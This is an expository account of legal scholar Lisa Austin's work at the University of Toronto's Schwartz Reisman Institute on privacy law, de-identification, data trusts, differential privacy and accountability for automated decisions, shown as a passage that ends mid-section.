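# Lisa Austin at the Schwartz Reisman Institute: data governance, digital power and the regulation of AI

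## The institute and Austin's posts in it

Lisa Austin is a professor of law at the University of Toronto who works on privacy, property and legal theory. From 2020 she helped to lead the university's Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society (SRI), where researchers from the sciences, social sciences and humanities study how AI and similar technologies affect societies and how to govern them. Much of her work concerns what companies and governments may do with data about people, and how outsiders can find out what they are doing. AI has made these old questions in privacy law more pressing, because many AI systems are trained on data about people and then used to make decisions about people.

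### The institute

SRI began with a $100 million donation to the University of Toronto in March 2019 from Gerald Schwartz, founder of the private equity firm Onex, and Heather Reisman, founder of the bookselling chain Indigo. It was the largest donation in the university's history, according to U of T News's *Landmark $100-million gift to the University of Toronto from Gerald Schwartz* (2019). The money was for the institute and a building, which U of T News described as a 750,000-square-foot complex for AI scientists, biomedical researchers and start-ups.

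In July 2019 two of the university's vice-presidents, Goel and Regehr, named Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and strategic management, as the institute's first director (*Appointment of Professor Gillian Hadfield as Director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute*, 2019). She also became the first holder of the Schwartz Reisman Chair, with a term running to June 30, 2024. On March 26, 2020, the institute appointed eight professors to set its research agenda with her (University of Toronto Faculty of Law, 2020). Austin came from law and David Lie, a computer security expert, from engineering. The others were computer scientists Sheila McIlraith and Toniann Pitassi, political scientists Peter Loewen and Wendy Wong, and philosophers Jennifer Nagel and Denis Walsh.

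According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Strategic Plan 2021–2024* (2021), members of the group met regularly for several months to explain to one another how AI was viewed in their own fields before the institute appointed its first wider circle of affiliated faculty. Two of the plan's four objectives were to do more research across disciplines and to found new fields. The other two concerned policy and "solutions", by which the institute meant things that a government or a company could adopt, such as private certification and auditing services under public oversight, and software that checks automated decisions for bias. The institute proposed to judge its work on these two objectives by counting the governance designs that governments, companies or civil society groups adopted or tried out.

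Some of the targets came from the agreement with the donors. Within three years, SRI's scholars were to produce 50 papers and one book a year, and at least ten of the papers had to pair a scientist with someone from the social sciences or humanities. The number of affiliated scholars was to double from 25 to 50 over ten years. In November 2026 the institute said its whole community, a broader group than the affiliates, had more than 180 researchers from 20 disciplines.

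In its 2021 plan, the institute argued that outdated data rules, a subject close to Austin's own field, were a central obstacle to AI for public purposes. It cited the COVID-19 pandemic, when slow privacy procedures delayed the analysis of health records. It added that data-sharing agreements often took months or years to negotiate and sometimes collapsed because lawyers feared a breach of privacy legislation. The institute published this argument in its own name, not Austin's.

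### Austin's training and the IT3 Lab

Austin earned her first degree in arts and science at McMaster University, followed by an MA in 1995, a master's in law in 1998 and a doctorate in philosophy in 2005, all at Toronto. She clerked for Justice Frank Iacobucci at the Supreme Court of Canada before joining the law faculty, and entered the Ontario bar in 2006. Her publications, listed in the University of Toronto Faculty of Law's *Lisa Austin*, range from the theory of property to police surveillance. "Enough About Me: Why Privacy is About Power, Not Consent (or Harm)", the title of a 2014 essay, is a fair indication of her direction.

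The Canadian Judicial Council approved Austin's model policy on public access to court records in 2005, and the Supreme Court of Canada based its own policy on it in 2009, according to the University of Alabama School of Law's *Speakers*. Canadian courts, including the Supreme Court, have cited her work on privacy many times.

By November 2018 Austin held the law faculty's chair in law and technology and a cross-appointment in electrical and computer engineering. She and Lie had founded the Information Technology, Transparency and Transformation Lab, or IT3 Lab, which the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's institute for the study of the internet, describes as a three-year project. They presented the lab to engineering graduates at the University of Toronto's *Fall Alumni Networking Lecture & Reception 2018* (2018). Austin told them that companies and governments can see more and more of what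 people do, while the technologies that make this possible have become less transparent, even to the people who build software with them. The lab aimed to narrow that gap for individuals, regulators and businesses.

It grew out of a project called AppTrans, which tested whether smartphone apps follow their privacy policies. A machine-learning program extracted from each policy what the developer claimed to collect. A second program analysed the app's code to find out what the app collected, and the researchers compared the results. About 60% of roughly 400 pairs of app and policy did not match, usually because the app collected more than its policy disclosed. About 85% of the violations came from code the developer had not written, mainly the advertising and analytics components that pay for free apps.

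Developers are supposed to disclose what those components do. Lie doubted that they could, because advertising companies disguise their code almost as thoroughly as malware writers do. He gave the figures in a public lecture, rounded and without an error rate for the program that read the policies, so they are best treated as rough estimates. Austin thought regulators could learn from the project too. Privacy commissioners mostly wait for an individual to complain and then send a human investigator, which she considered hopeless when thousands of new apps appear every day. Automated checks could at least show them where to look first.

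Another of the lab's projects dealt with police access to communications data. For years the Canadian government had treated the name and address behind an internet account as "phonebook information" that police could get without a warrant. The Supreme Court disagreed in its 2014 *Spencer* decision, ruling that the constitution protects this information because police can use it to identify someone who is acting anonymously online. Austin described the consultations that followed as a shouting match over whether such data were "really" private, and she wanted to look for technical ways around the dispute.

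Lie gave the example of police requesting a list of every phone that connected to a particular cell tower to find out whether a few suspects were nearby. A technique called private set intersection compares the police list with the phone company's list and reveals only the entries on both, so the police learn nothing about bystanders. The company also does not learn whom the police suspect. Austin and Lie continued their joint work at SRI, where they shifted mainly to data sharing through trusted intermediaries.

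### From research lead to faculty affiliate

Austin was a research lead from March 2020. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Improving private sector privacy for Ontarians* shows that she still had that title when she and Hadfield responded to the Ontario government's consultation on privacy in the private sector. The province had opened the consultation in August 2020. She had also become an associate director by SRI's 2022 conference, and Absolutely Interdisciplinary's *Speakers* (2022) lists her under that title.

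Austin gave up the associate directorship in the autumn of 2023 to spend a year at Harvard. She moved to the looser role of faculty affiliate at the Schwartz Reisman Institute, which called her its "outgoing" associate director in *SRI leadership team welcomes Beth Coleman, Kelly Lyons, and Anna Su*. Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner, on whose advisory council she sat, also listed her as a past associate director and as a 2023–24 visiting scholar at the Berkman Klein Center's Institute for Rebooting Social Media. At Harvard she worked on rights to information held by private companies, the subject of a workshop there in May 2024.

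In June 2024 the University of Toronto Faculty of Law (2024) announced that Austin would return as associate director for the 2024–25 academic year. Her later posts are harder to date. Her law faculty profile still gave her that title in March 2026, as did an undated profile on SRI's own site in December 2025. But in April 2026 the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Who We Are* listed McIlraith as the only associate director, and in November 2026 the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Our Community* listed Austin among the faculty affiliates. Staff profiles often keep old titles, so the later pages are the better guide. Austin is now an affiliate, and if she returned in 2024 as planned, her second spell as associate director had ended by April 2026.

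Hadfield stepped down as the institute's director in December 2023 and is now at Johns Hopkins University. Kelly Lyons, a professor of information, filled in for six months, and Lie began a four-year term as director on July 1, 2024. The university also split Hadfield's chair in two and gave the halves, for five years, to Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud, computer scientists who work on AI safety. This field studies how to keep AI systems from behaving in harmful or unintended ways. Both men were working at the AI company Anthropic when they took up their posts, and Grosse was still on its alignment team in April 2026.

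Lie said in the University of Toronto's *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute* that a top priority was to make SRI and the university Canada's main place for AI safety research. Geoffrey Hinton, the Toronto computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, was on the institute's advisory board at the time and had become its strategic advisor by April 2026.

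In 2020, a law professor ran SRI and held its only chair, and another law professor was among the research leads. By 2026, every professor on its leadership page was a computer scientist or an engineer. The balance among the research leads has hardly changed, with three of the eight coming from computing and engineering both in 2020 and now.

The research leads still include one from law, Anna Su, who has held the post since the autumn of 2023. Su's field is international human rights, while Austin's is privacy and property. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Eight research leads drive SRI’s mission forward with new projects* outlined Su's plans for 2025–26, which included work on the law governing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and possible guidance for regulators on therapy and legal chatbots.

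### Personal information, consent and de-identification

Most of what Austin proposed at the institute starts from her dissatisfaction with privacy statutes. A typical one is Canada's Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, which Parliament passed in 2000 for the private sector. It regulates only personal information, meaning information about an identifiable individual. A company that collects such information must explain why, obtain the person's consent in most cases, keep to the stated purpose, protect the information and let the person see it. A regulator, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, investigates complaints.

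Because that definition uses the word "identifiable", a record can count as personal information without containing a name, as long as someone could work out whom it concerns. If nobody could, the record falls outside the definition and most of the company's duties do not apply to it.

Consent is the usual legal basis for collecting or using personal information. App users generally give it by accepting a privacy policy, which the regulator also uses to judge what the company may do. Hardly anyone reads these policies, as Lie remarked in 2018, and if the AppTrans figures are even roughly right, a user who did read them would often be misinformed.

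Legislatures can also dispense with consent. In autumn 2018 Statistics Canada, the national statistics agency, requested records of individual customers' transactions from banks. An audience member at the alumni lecture asked whether that was constitutional. Austin thought the agency probably had the power to compel the banks, but that having the power did not make using it a good idea. The agency was bound by unusually strict confidentiality rules, with criminal penalties for its staff, but she thought it had handled the public relations badly. As she understood the plan, the agency needed identifiable records to match them with demographic data it already held, and would de-identify them afterwards.

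To de-identify data is to remove or alter the details that point to an individual. Here is an invented record from a pharmacy, before and after:

| Field | Original record | De-identified record |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Maria Costa | deleted |
| Date of birth | March 14, 1986 | 1986 |
| Postal code | M6G 2K4 | M6G |
| Medicine | Insulin | Insulin |
| Date collected | June 3, 2026 | June 2026 |

Deleting only the name would not be enough. A Canadian postal code may cover one side of a street or a single apartment building, and few people in so small an area share a full date of birth. Anyone with a list of names, birth dates and postal codes, such as the records of a shop's loyalty scheme, could re-identify the record by matching it to the list, and learn that Maria Costa takes insulin. The right-hand column replaces exact values with broad ones, which makes re-identification harder because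 the record could describe many people.

The protection also makes the record less useful, because a researcher could not tell from the month alone whether patients collect their insulin on time. Nor does it guarantee anonymity. A person who already knows some other fact about Costa may still be able to pick her out, and the risk rises with every further detail in the record. Austin made both points in 2018. She said that large sets of records about individuals are very hard to de-identify properly, and cited data from AOL, Netflix and the Australian health system that outsiders had re-identified after release. Many of the methods that lower the risk also make the data less accurate, which defeats the purpose of releasing them if the aim was to help others innovate.

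She later applied the same objection to Canada's proposed Consumer Privacy Protection Act, which never became law. In a Schwartz Reisman Institute commentary, she, Lie and two colleagues in computing, Aleksandar Nikolov and Nicolas Papernot, argued that the bill would fail to protect privacy because it relied on de-identified data.

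## Data governance: who decides how data are used

In December 2021 Canadians learned that their federal government had been using location data from mobile phones to study how people moved during the COVID-19 pandemic. News reports put the number of devices at 33 million. The government had obtained data from the phone company Telus and the analytics firm BlueDot as early as March 2020, according to Citizen Lab's *Mobility Data and Canadian Privacy Law Explained* (2022). The Public Health Agency of Canada wanted to know, for example, how many trips people made between two cities, because more travel would make an outbreak in one more likely to reach the other. The data were de-identified, so the agency's privacy staff concluded that the Privacy Act, which covers federal bodies, did not apply.

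Austin opened a short 2022 comment in the journal *Surveillance & Society* with this case. She pointed out that no regulator had overseen the de-identification beforehand. Even if the companies had done it well, somebody still had to decide how to use the data, whether that was the people carrying the phones, the government, the companies that first collected the data, or someone else. Austin called this the "who decides?" question, and privacy law had no answer to it.

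The Privacy Commissioner later investigated 12 complaints. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation into the collection and use of de-identified mobility data* (2023), the agency gave a lower figure than the press, just under 14 million people. Telus had replaced each phone's identifying numbers with scrambled codes. Government researchers could view records of single devices on Telus's system but download only group totals.

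The Commissioner did not consider scrambled codes enough on their own, citing a study of 1.5 million phone users in which four places and times were enough to single out 95% of them. But the contracts, access controls and grouping brought the risk of identifying someone below the legal threshold of a "serious possibility", so the Commissioner found the complaints not well-founded. The Privacy Act therefore did not apply, and the Commissioner could only make recommendations and could not settle whether the agency should have had the data at all.

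### Social legibility

Austin expects the obvious remedy, strengthening people's privacy rights and extending them to de-identified data, to fail. She takes her reasons from political scientist James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998), a study of how ambitious government plans went wrong. Scott observed that a state cannot tax, vaccinate or conscript a population until officials have divided it into units they can see and count. He called this condition legibility. Austin uses "social legibility" to mean making some part of social life visible and countable in order to govern it.

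Austin finds three defects in privacy law. The first is that it is too narrow, because it protects only individuals from becoming legible. In James Scott's account of legibility, the units made legible could also be villages, fields or trees. A table of trips between two cities identifies nobody, but a government can use it to decide where to impose a lockdown that binds everyone who lives there.

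Privacy law also comes too late, because it applies once an organisation collects or uses data, when someone has already chosen what to count and how to classify it. Austin stresses that these choices help shape the world they describe. Scott's planners, for instance, pushed out local knowledge that did not fit their grids. Categories can also leave out a lot. The Telus data registered movement only when a phone passed from one cell tower's area to another's. Because a rural tower could cover an area 70 kilometres across, a farmer could drive a long way without appearing to move.

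Her third objection is that privacy law focuses on individual rights and harms and neglects the structures people would need to make decisions together. Scott thought that a private sphere, democratic elections and an economy too complex to manage had helped people resist authoritarian planning. Austin doubts that the private sector still restrains the state, because governments now use data that companies have gathered. Companies also use data to govern much of daily life, on a global scale that puts them largely beyond democratic control. She therefore wants the law to create new forms of collective organisation.

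Austin's comment treats privacy as part of a wider theory of data governance, concerned with the "fair and just terms of social legibility". Depending on the case, the right decision-maker may be an individual, a democratic institution, a corporation or a social group acting together. The comment gives democratic institutions no priority and offers no rule for choosing among the four. Austin presents it as an agenda for reform and leaves most of the theory unwritten.

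Austin applies this idea to a proposed opt-out. *Collection and Use of Mobility Data by the Government of Canada* (2022), a report by the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, recommended letting Canadians opt out of such programmes and extending privacy statutes to de-identified data. In her view, an opt-out would not protect privacy if nobody could realistically re-identify the data. A person who opts out may instead not want to take part in something they disagree with, like a shopper who refuses to buy clothes made with child labour. The clothes do not harm the shopper, but the shopper has a stake in a society that reflects their values.

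That reasoning could support an opt-out by default when a company chooses to share its customers' data for a good cause. Austin is more hesitant about important public health data, because opt-outs could leave gaps that harm everyone. The mobility case fits both descriptions, since Telus supplied its data through a programme called "Data for Good" and the agency used them to fight an epidemic. Her distinction therefore explains why people might disagree about an opt-out in that case, but it doesn't settle whether customers should have had one.

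In *COVID-19 and the Data Governance Gap*, Austin (2023) made the framework more usable by asking on what basis decisions are made, and with what accountability and oversight, as well as who makes them. In the mobility case, the agency and its suppliers decided, on the basis of contracts and an internal finding that the data were not personal. Outside scrutiny came mainly after the story broke. The Commissioner's office had earlier offered to review the de-identification methods, but neither Telus nor the government research centre working with it followed up. Austin's main example was contact tracing apps, which warn people that they have been near someone infected. She thought the apps had exposed many governance problems that remained unsolved.

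### Safe sharing sites

In *Safe Sharing Sites* (2019), Austin and David Lie proposed a way for one organisation to analyse another's data without receiving them. They wanted an alternative to "open data", the practice of de-identifying records and publishing them for anyone to use. Published data cannot be recalled, and nobody can know what other data or methods will be available to re-identify people in ten years.

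Suppose a hospital holds patient records and a drug company wants to know whether a medicine shortens hospital stays. The hospital gives the company a description of its database, or a de-identified version to practise on. The company writes a program and sends it to the safe sharing site, which belongs to neither of them. The site runs the program on the full records and releases only the result. It also keeps a registry of the legal authority the hospital claims for sharing the data, the jurisdiction they fall under, who is using them and for what purpose. Regulators could inspect and audit the entries, partly with automated tools, but an entry does not certify that the sharing is lawful.

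Statistics Canada runs secure centres where approved researchers can analyse detailed records. Austin and Lie wanted a more general service, independent of both sides, and cited a lawsuit to show why independence matters. British Columbia had sued tobacco companies to recover the cost of treating smokers, and Philip Morris demanded access to the health databases behind the claim. The province offered access through a Statistics Canada centre. Philip Morris refused, in part because the centre would control the analysis and keep an audit trail that the province could obtain. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled against the company in 2018 based on the wording of the statute and did not settle the larger question of fairness. Austin and Lie expected similar disputes over automated decisions, where a person who alleges bias may need to examine the data used to train the system.

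Austin and Lie acknowledged the site's limits. Results can leak information, and researchers have recovered details about individuals from a finished machine-learning model without seeing its training data. Holding several organisations' data in one site would also make a breach more serious. Most importantly for Austin's later argument, the site does not determine whether a particular use is acceptable, so the rules for that have to come from outside it. Austin and Lie insisted that sharing data about people always involves norms, even when the data identify nobody. One of their examples was Mukurtu, software for Indigenous cultural archives, which its developers built around communities' own rules about who may see what.

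### Sidewalk Labs' urban data trust

People use the term "data trust" for anything from a store of data to a legal trust, in which trustees hold property for the benefit of others. Austin and Lie saw promise in the legal version because it could create an independent decision-maker without new legislation. They also saw obstacles. Data can be owned only in limited circumstances, and Ontario law gives little support to trusts that serve a purpose instead of named beneficiaries, because nobody has standing to enforce them.

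Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, planned a very different kind of trust for Toronto, but it was never set up. In 2017 the company won a bid to redevelop Quayside, a 12-acre site on the waterfront. Its plan relied on cameras and sensors that would record traffic, cycling and even energy use in homes. Passers-by could hardly consent to each sensor, so the company created a category called "urban data" for information collected in such places and proposed an Urban Data Trust to oversee it.

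National Magazine's *Designing data trusts* describes the proposed body as a non-profit with a chief data officer and a charter for data use. Anyone who wanted to collect data in the district would have had to sign a contract with it. Dan Doctoroff, who ran Sidewalk Labs, told MPs that applicants would have to explain what they meant to collect, how they would use it and whether it would be open to others. He said his own company would apply like everyone else (openparliament.ca). Signs would have informed the public about the sensors, and anyone who objected would have had no option but to leave the area.

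Austin and Lie (2021), in *Data Trusts and the Governance of Smart Environments*, argued that Sidewalk Labs' data trust model was incoherent because it was unclear what problem the trust was supposed to solve. Sidewalk Labs had promised to make de-identified data as open as possible, to calm fears that it would build a monopoly. It also wanted the trust to review the collection and use of data, because data that reveal nothing about an individual can still harm groups. But disclosure can cause the same harms, and once the data were public the trust would have had no control over how anyone used them.

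They found the trust's relation to existing law just as unclear. As a private non-profit, it would have fallen under neither the federal privacy statute for businesses nor the provincial one for public bodies. The trust, which Sidewalk Labs had proposed as a safeguard, would therefore have stood, in their words, "entirely outside of the public regulatory framework for privacy protection". They also objected that the plan did not make clear who would hold the trust to account. The Centre for Free Expression (2019) had raised the related problem that Sidewalk Labs had defined "urban data" and drafted the rules for governing it, although those rules would apply to its own business.

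Austin and Lie offered this as one set of reasons for the trust's failure, which came before the end of the wider project. Sidewalk Labs withdrew in 2020 and blamed economic uncertainty. *Lessons from Sidewalk Toronto* (Botero Arcila, 2025) describes a lawsuit by the Canadian Civil Liberties Association and the pandemic as the final blow. Alison Paprica, a health policy researcher at the University of Toronto, told National Magazine that the main mistake was involving the people concerned too little and too late. The 2021 diagnosis is mostly about design, and a coherent trust could still have lacked public support, so Paprica's explanation fits better with Austin's later emphasis on participation.

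Under their 2019 scheme, a trust would decide who may use the data and for what, and a safe sharing site would carry out the decision without publishing the records. This would have removed the conflict between oversight and open data at Quayside, but left open how to choose the trustees.

### The letter to Ontario

In 2020, Austin and Gillian Hadfield put these ideas to the Government of Ontario in a response to its discussion paper, *Ontario Private Sector Privacy Reform* (2020). They told the province that privacy law was still designed for data passing between one person and one organisation. Third parties now take part at many stages, and consumers do not understand what happens to their data.

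This made consent a weak safeguard, but Austin and Hadfield were wary of Ontario's suggestion that companies could do without it in some cases. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's summary, they proposed that a company that does not rely on consent should have to be transparent and show that its collection, use and disclosure of data are reasonable. This would shift to the company a burden that consent places on the customer. Much would depend on who decides what is reasonable, and by what standard.

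They also objected to regulating "features of the data alone", such as whether a file contains names. The same records may be dangerous on a public website but fairly safe in a secure system that answers only approved questions. A law should therefore address the analysis and the computing environment in which it takes place. They had in mind techniques such as differential privacy, which limits how much the result of an analysis can reveal about any one person.

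Austin and Lie used an attack like this one to explain why blocking questions about individuals is not enough to protect privacy. At a hypothetical clinic, 100 patients have HIV, and the database blocks questions about individuals. Someone asks how many patients have HIV and gets the answer 100, then asks how many patients other than David Roy have it and gets 99. Together, the two answers reveal that Roy has HIV.

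Differential privacy counters it with randomness. In one version, each patient tosses a coin before answering. Patients who get heads tell the truth, while those who get tails toss again and answer "yes" for heads or "no" for tails. Among 1,000 patients, the second toss produces an average of 250 "yes" answers that are false or true only by chance. The 500 truthful patients include 50 with HIV, so the clinic records 300 "yes" answers. An analyst who knows the procedure subtracts 250 and doubles the remaining 50 to estimate that 100 patients have HIV.

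Roy's "yes" is now only weak evidence that he has HIV, because patients with HIV say yes three times in four and patients without it still say yes one time in four. Changing one person's true status can therefore change the probability of any given answer by at most a factor of three. In general, differential privacy caps that factor at *e*^ε, where a smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. Here *e*^ε is 3, so ε is about 1.1.

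The coin flips make the analyst's estimate less accurate. Because coins seldom fall exactly evenly, the estimate would typically miss the true figure by about 27 patients. A secure site that holds the true records could count them first and add a small random number to the total. With the same limit of three, the typical error would fall to about one patient. But every further question uses up some of the protection. With the simplest method, a site that had to answer 100 questions would need 100 times as much noise in each answer. A safe sharing site knows the planned computation in advance, so it can add only as much noise as that computation needs.

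A statute that regulates data only according to whether they are identifiable does not account for these differences. Austin and Hadfield told Ontario that it was trying to "shoehorn new approaches into old categories". Differential privacy is also limited, because the clinic's total would remain accurate enough for an insurer to raise premiums across the neighbourhood, and the choice of ε does not determine whether the insurer should do so.

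On June 17, 2021, Ontario published a white paper proposing a privacy statute for the private sector, which the province lacked (Blakes' *New Ontario consultation on private sector privacy*). The proposed law would still have been based on consent. A lawyer quoted in Law Times' *Ontario seeking input on provincial privacy law* found this odd for a new statute and called consent "kind of illusory".

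The responsible minister had indicated that Ontario might act if federal reform proved insufficient. By January 2025, there had been no recent public sign that it intended to, according to Torys' *The Canadian privacy and AI landscape without Bill C-27* (2025). The changes Ontario announced in March 2026 concerned cyber security and access to information in public services. The federal government tried again on June 15, 2026, when it introduced Bill C-36, a new privacy statute for business (WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the Future of Canada's Federal Private Sector Privacy Law* (2026)). There is still no Ontario statute to show whether the reasonableness test in Austin and Hadfield's letter would work.

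### Democratic control, bottom-up trusts and the individual

Austin's criticism of individual rights has a close parallel in American legal theory. Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, argues that companies collect data mainly to learn how people resemble one another. Suppose 10,000 drivers let an insurer track them, and it finds that people who drive late at night have more accidents. It could then charge every night-shift nurse more, including those who refused tracking. Neither the volunteers' consent nor a right to delete one's own data would protect those nurses. Viljoen concludes that only democratic forms of governance can represent everyone with an interest in the data, and that the central wrong is often the inequality that data use creates or deepens.

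Austin agrees that individual control is too narrow, but democracy is only one of the possible decision-makers she lists. A good argument for keeping the list open is that an Indigenous community that wants authority over its own archives may have little reason to hand the decision to a national majority. But the list also includes corporations, so it does not by itself show what was wrong with Telus and a government agency settling the use of mobility data between themselves. Under Viljoen's theory, the direct objection is that the public had no say. Austin would have to appeal to fair and just terms of legibility, which she does not specify in her 2022 comment. Her 2023 questions about basis and accountability partly fill this gap.

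In 2019, Sylvie Delacroix, a legal scholar, and Neil Lawrence, a computer scientist, proposed a more individual approach, which they called "bottom-up" data trusts. People would pool their legal rights over their data and appoint a trustee with a duty to act in their interest. They could choose among many trusts with different aims and move from one to another. Austin replied in 2022 that the debate would be "far too narrow" if it considered only intermediaries that manage individual rights better. The insurance example supports her, because a trust for tracked drivers would have no duty to the nurse who never joined. But Delacroix and Lawrence's trusts would let a member who disagrees leave, which Austin's groups may not.

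A group that decides how data are used can override its own members. A neighbourhood might vote to share data that some residents consider private, and those residents may have the most to fear from exposure. Austin argues that privacy remains "of vital importance" within data governance, and that individuals may have other interests strong enough to justify rights of control, participation or contestation. An outvoted resident could then at least challenge the decision, and in some cases refuse to take part. Austin does not say when refusal should prevail, and her worry about gaps in public health data suggests that sometimes it should not.

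## Digital power, the rule of law and democratic institutions

People affected by decisions about how to use data need a way to hold the decision-maker to account, whoever that is. In *Digital Power and Law's Rule*, Austin (2024) looked for one in the rule of law, the ideal that law should constrain power and make it answerable to those subject to it. The essay contains her fullest discussion of how AI and automation affect public accountability. She wrote it as a comment on *Law's Rule* (2022) by the legal philosopher Gerald Postema and presents most of her position as additions to his.

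### Arbitrary power in private hands

Lawyers usually discuss the rule of law as a limit on governments. In Joseph Raz's well-known version, as Austin describes it, the ideal applies only once a state chooses to act through law, so it has little bearing on a company that influences people by other means. Postema's version covers arbitrary power of any kind. He mainly uses "power" to mean the capacity to influence someone who is markedly dependent. The holder need not use this capacity to have an effect, because people behave differently towards someone who could harm them.

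Postema calls power arbitrary when its holder answers to nobody and exercises it unilaterally, so that only the holder's perspective counts. A decision can therefore be reasoned and entirely predictable but still arbitrary. Suppose a platform always closes an account after three complaints. Its users know what to expect, but they had no say in the rule and cannot appeal. Austin thinks this definition makes it easy to see what is wrong with company ethics committees and other self-regulation, which do not answer to the public they affect.

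Postema also argues that companies usually exercise digital power indirectly, by combining data about many people and using the result to influence others. One example is the insurer that charges night-shift nurses more because of what it learned from other drivers.

Courts and regulators cannot check all this power alone. Postema's first two principles of the rule of law are sovereignty, which means that rulers govern by law and obey it, and equality, which means that the law protects everyone it binds. Under his third, fidelity, ordinary members of a community as well as officials are responsible for holding one another to account under the law. People learn to do this in public places and in associations. Postema fears that misinformation and the move of social life onto platforms are eroding this habit. Austin agrees, but thinks digital technology also does more direct damage.

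### The bank and its employees

One of Postema's examples comes from *The Grapes of Wrath*, John Steinbeck's 1939 novel, in which a bank's agents deliver eviction notices to farmers and insist that the bank is responsible, not them. Postema rejects this excuse because, although the bank's structure puts its agents in a position to dominate the farmers, he holds that only people dominate, so people must answer for it. He says the same of the coders, engineers, data brokers and corporate leaders behind digital systems.

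Austin considers this partly wrong, because we do hold banks accountable as banks. A customer can sue a bank without finding out which employee made the decision, because the law makes the bank a legal person and treats its employees' acts as its own. The bank exists as an agent only because the law created it. Austin reasons that if law can create a new kind of agent, it can create other social structures too, and that lawyers who ask only how to restrain those who now hold power overlook this ability.

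Austin does not suggest that legal personhood would solve the problems of digital power. One suggestion she makes is that companies should wield this power only where the law authorises it. Human beings may do whatever the law does not forbid, but corporations are legal creations and do not have an equal moral claim to that freedom. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires a legal basis for processing personal data and exempts people's household activities. Austin cites it as a precedent but says it is too limited to serve as a blueprint.

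Law could also create bodies, such as data trusts, to counterbalance the data companies, or require engineers to build digital infrastructure that is harder to abuse. Austin borrows the idea of "infrastructural publics", the varied groups of people whom an infrastructure affects, from the legal scholars Benedict Kingsbury and Nahuel Maisley. A court might recognise such a group through a class action, or a statute might give it a right to be consulted.

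Postema accepts that the rule of law concerns structures, so the disagreement with Austin is largely about emphasis. Austin shows that lawmakers have more choices than Postema discusses, but offers little guidance on choosing among them. A new trust or public authority would itself hold power that someone would also have to check.

### What automation removes

Austin's second criticism starts from how a bank acts in practice, through many employees who also live in a society with its own norms. If an internal rule seems unjust or does not suit local conditions, an employee may adapt it, refuse to apply it or tell a journalist. Austin calls this "distributed human agency". Managers have to coordinate these employees and can never control them completely. Software coordinates decisions far more effectively, so the organisation gains power and society's norms have less influence on what it does.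 This can happen even if the organisation's rules stay the same.

She develops the point with the facts of *R. v. Spencer*, the Supreme Court of Canada's 2014 case on anonymous internet use. Police had the IP address of an internet connection that someone had used to download child pornography. Without a warrant, they asked the internet provider for the subscriber's name and address, then used this information to obtain a warrant to search the home. The court ruled that the request was itself an unconstitutional search. It still admitted the evidence because the police had reasonably believed they were acting lawfully and the offences were serious.

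According to Austin, the court also said that asking a provider differs in kind from questioning witnesses but did not explain why, and she offers two reasons. When police show a suspect's photograph around a neighbourhood, each resident decides whether to help and whether the police deserve trust, and everyone can see what the police are doing. When police ask a telecom company, one company decides for all its customers and nobody else knows. In her view, a warrant makes up for these lost checks, so the police may need one even if the information is no more private than what a neighbour could have told them.

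Austin (2016), in *Technological Tattletales and Constitutional Black Holes*, had already described how getting information from a company differs in practice from questioning neighbours. Police need time to collect what neighbours know because it is scattered among many people, while a company can easily copy exact records. Rogers, one of Canada's three largest providers, reported 113,655 requests in 2014. A provider's employees have to follow company policy instead of their own views, and may live far from the people an investigation affects. Police also gain special access, since anyone may question a neighbour but a provider may not normally give one customer's details to another.

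Police who depend on residents' cooperation have to earn their trust, so residents help shape how the police behave. A warrant restores only part of what is lost when police no longer need that cooperation, because a judge can refuse an unjustified search but cannot take the residents' place in that relationship. Austin also expects courts to become less effective as police use of data grows more complex. She wants new forms of oversight in which people subject to public or private power take part, though she does not design one.

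In *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, Hendrix (2026) reports that Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, law professors at Boston University, argue that the design of AI systems is fundamentally incompatible with civic institutions, including the rule of law. Austin's argument does not need such a broad claim, and it applies wherever a system takes over decisions that many people used to make.

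### An automated loan decision

The following example is only an illustration, as Austin does not work through a case of automated lending. A bank refuses business loans to anyone whose income fell by more than 20% in the past year. Loan officers in 50 branches apply the rule. In one town, roadworks close the main street for four months and a baker's income falls by 25%. The local officer knows that the street has reopened and approves the baker's loan as an exception. After several such cases, officers press head office to change the rule.

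The bank then replaces the officers with software that applies the same rule. It refuses the baker and every other shopkeeper on the street in seconds. Nobody at the bank knows about the roadworks. The few managers who could change the rule see how many borrowers fail to repay, but not how many sound businesses the bank turned away. The bank always set the rule unilaterally, but now nobody in the town can soften it.

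The same discretion, however, would have let the officer favour friends or turn down an immigrant baker with identical accounts, and informal norms would not prevent this in a community that accepted it. The software makes no exceptions. A regulator could also test it with pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, which would be much harder to do with 50 officers who each judge differently.

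Austin conceded much of this in 2016. She wrote that citizens who help the police out of spite, or refuse to help out of prejudice, can distort justice as badly as officials do, and she pointed to racial segregation in the Jim Crow South. Her 2024 essay does not return to the problem. Even Postema's example is awkward for her, because the bank in Steinbeck's novel had many human agents and they still delivered the eviction notices.

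These objections rule out a general preference for human discretion, but Austin is still right on the narrower point that automation removes a possible check, which the bank ought to replace. For example, it could let refused applicants appeal to someone with the authority to make exceptions. The case for automation would also be weaker if the bank trained its software on the officers' past decisions, because the software could then reproduce their prejudices.

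Austin does not oppose automation in itself. She compares AI with the police, whose use of force is not how law itself guides people, though law may fail in practice without it. The law must authorise and limit that force, and she wants it to do the same for AI, which could then help check whether companies obey the law. She makes this proposal as part of her argument about hidden data flows.

### Humans in the loop and the question of blame

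Lawmakers often respond to automation by requiring a person to take part in the decision, an approach known as "human in the loop". The GDPR, for instance, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by machine. Austin is cautious about such rules because of what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls "moral crumple zones". When something goes wrong in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame and so protect the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

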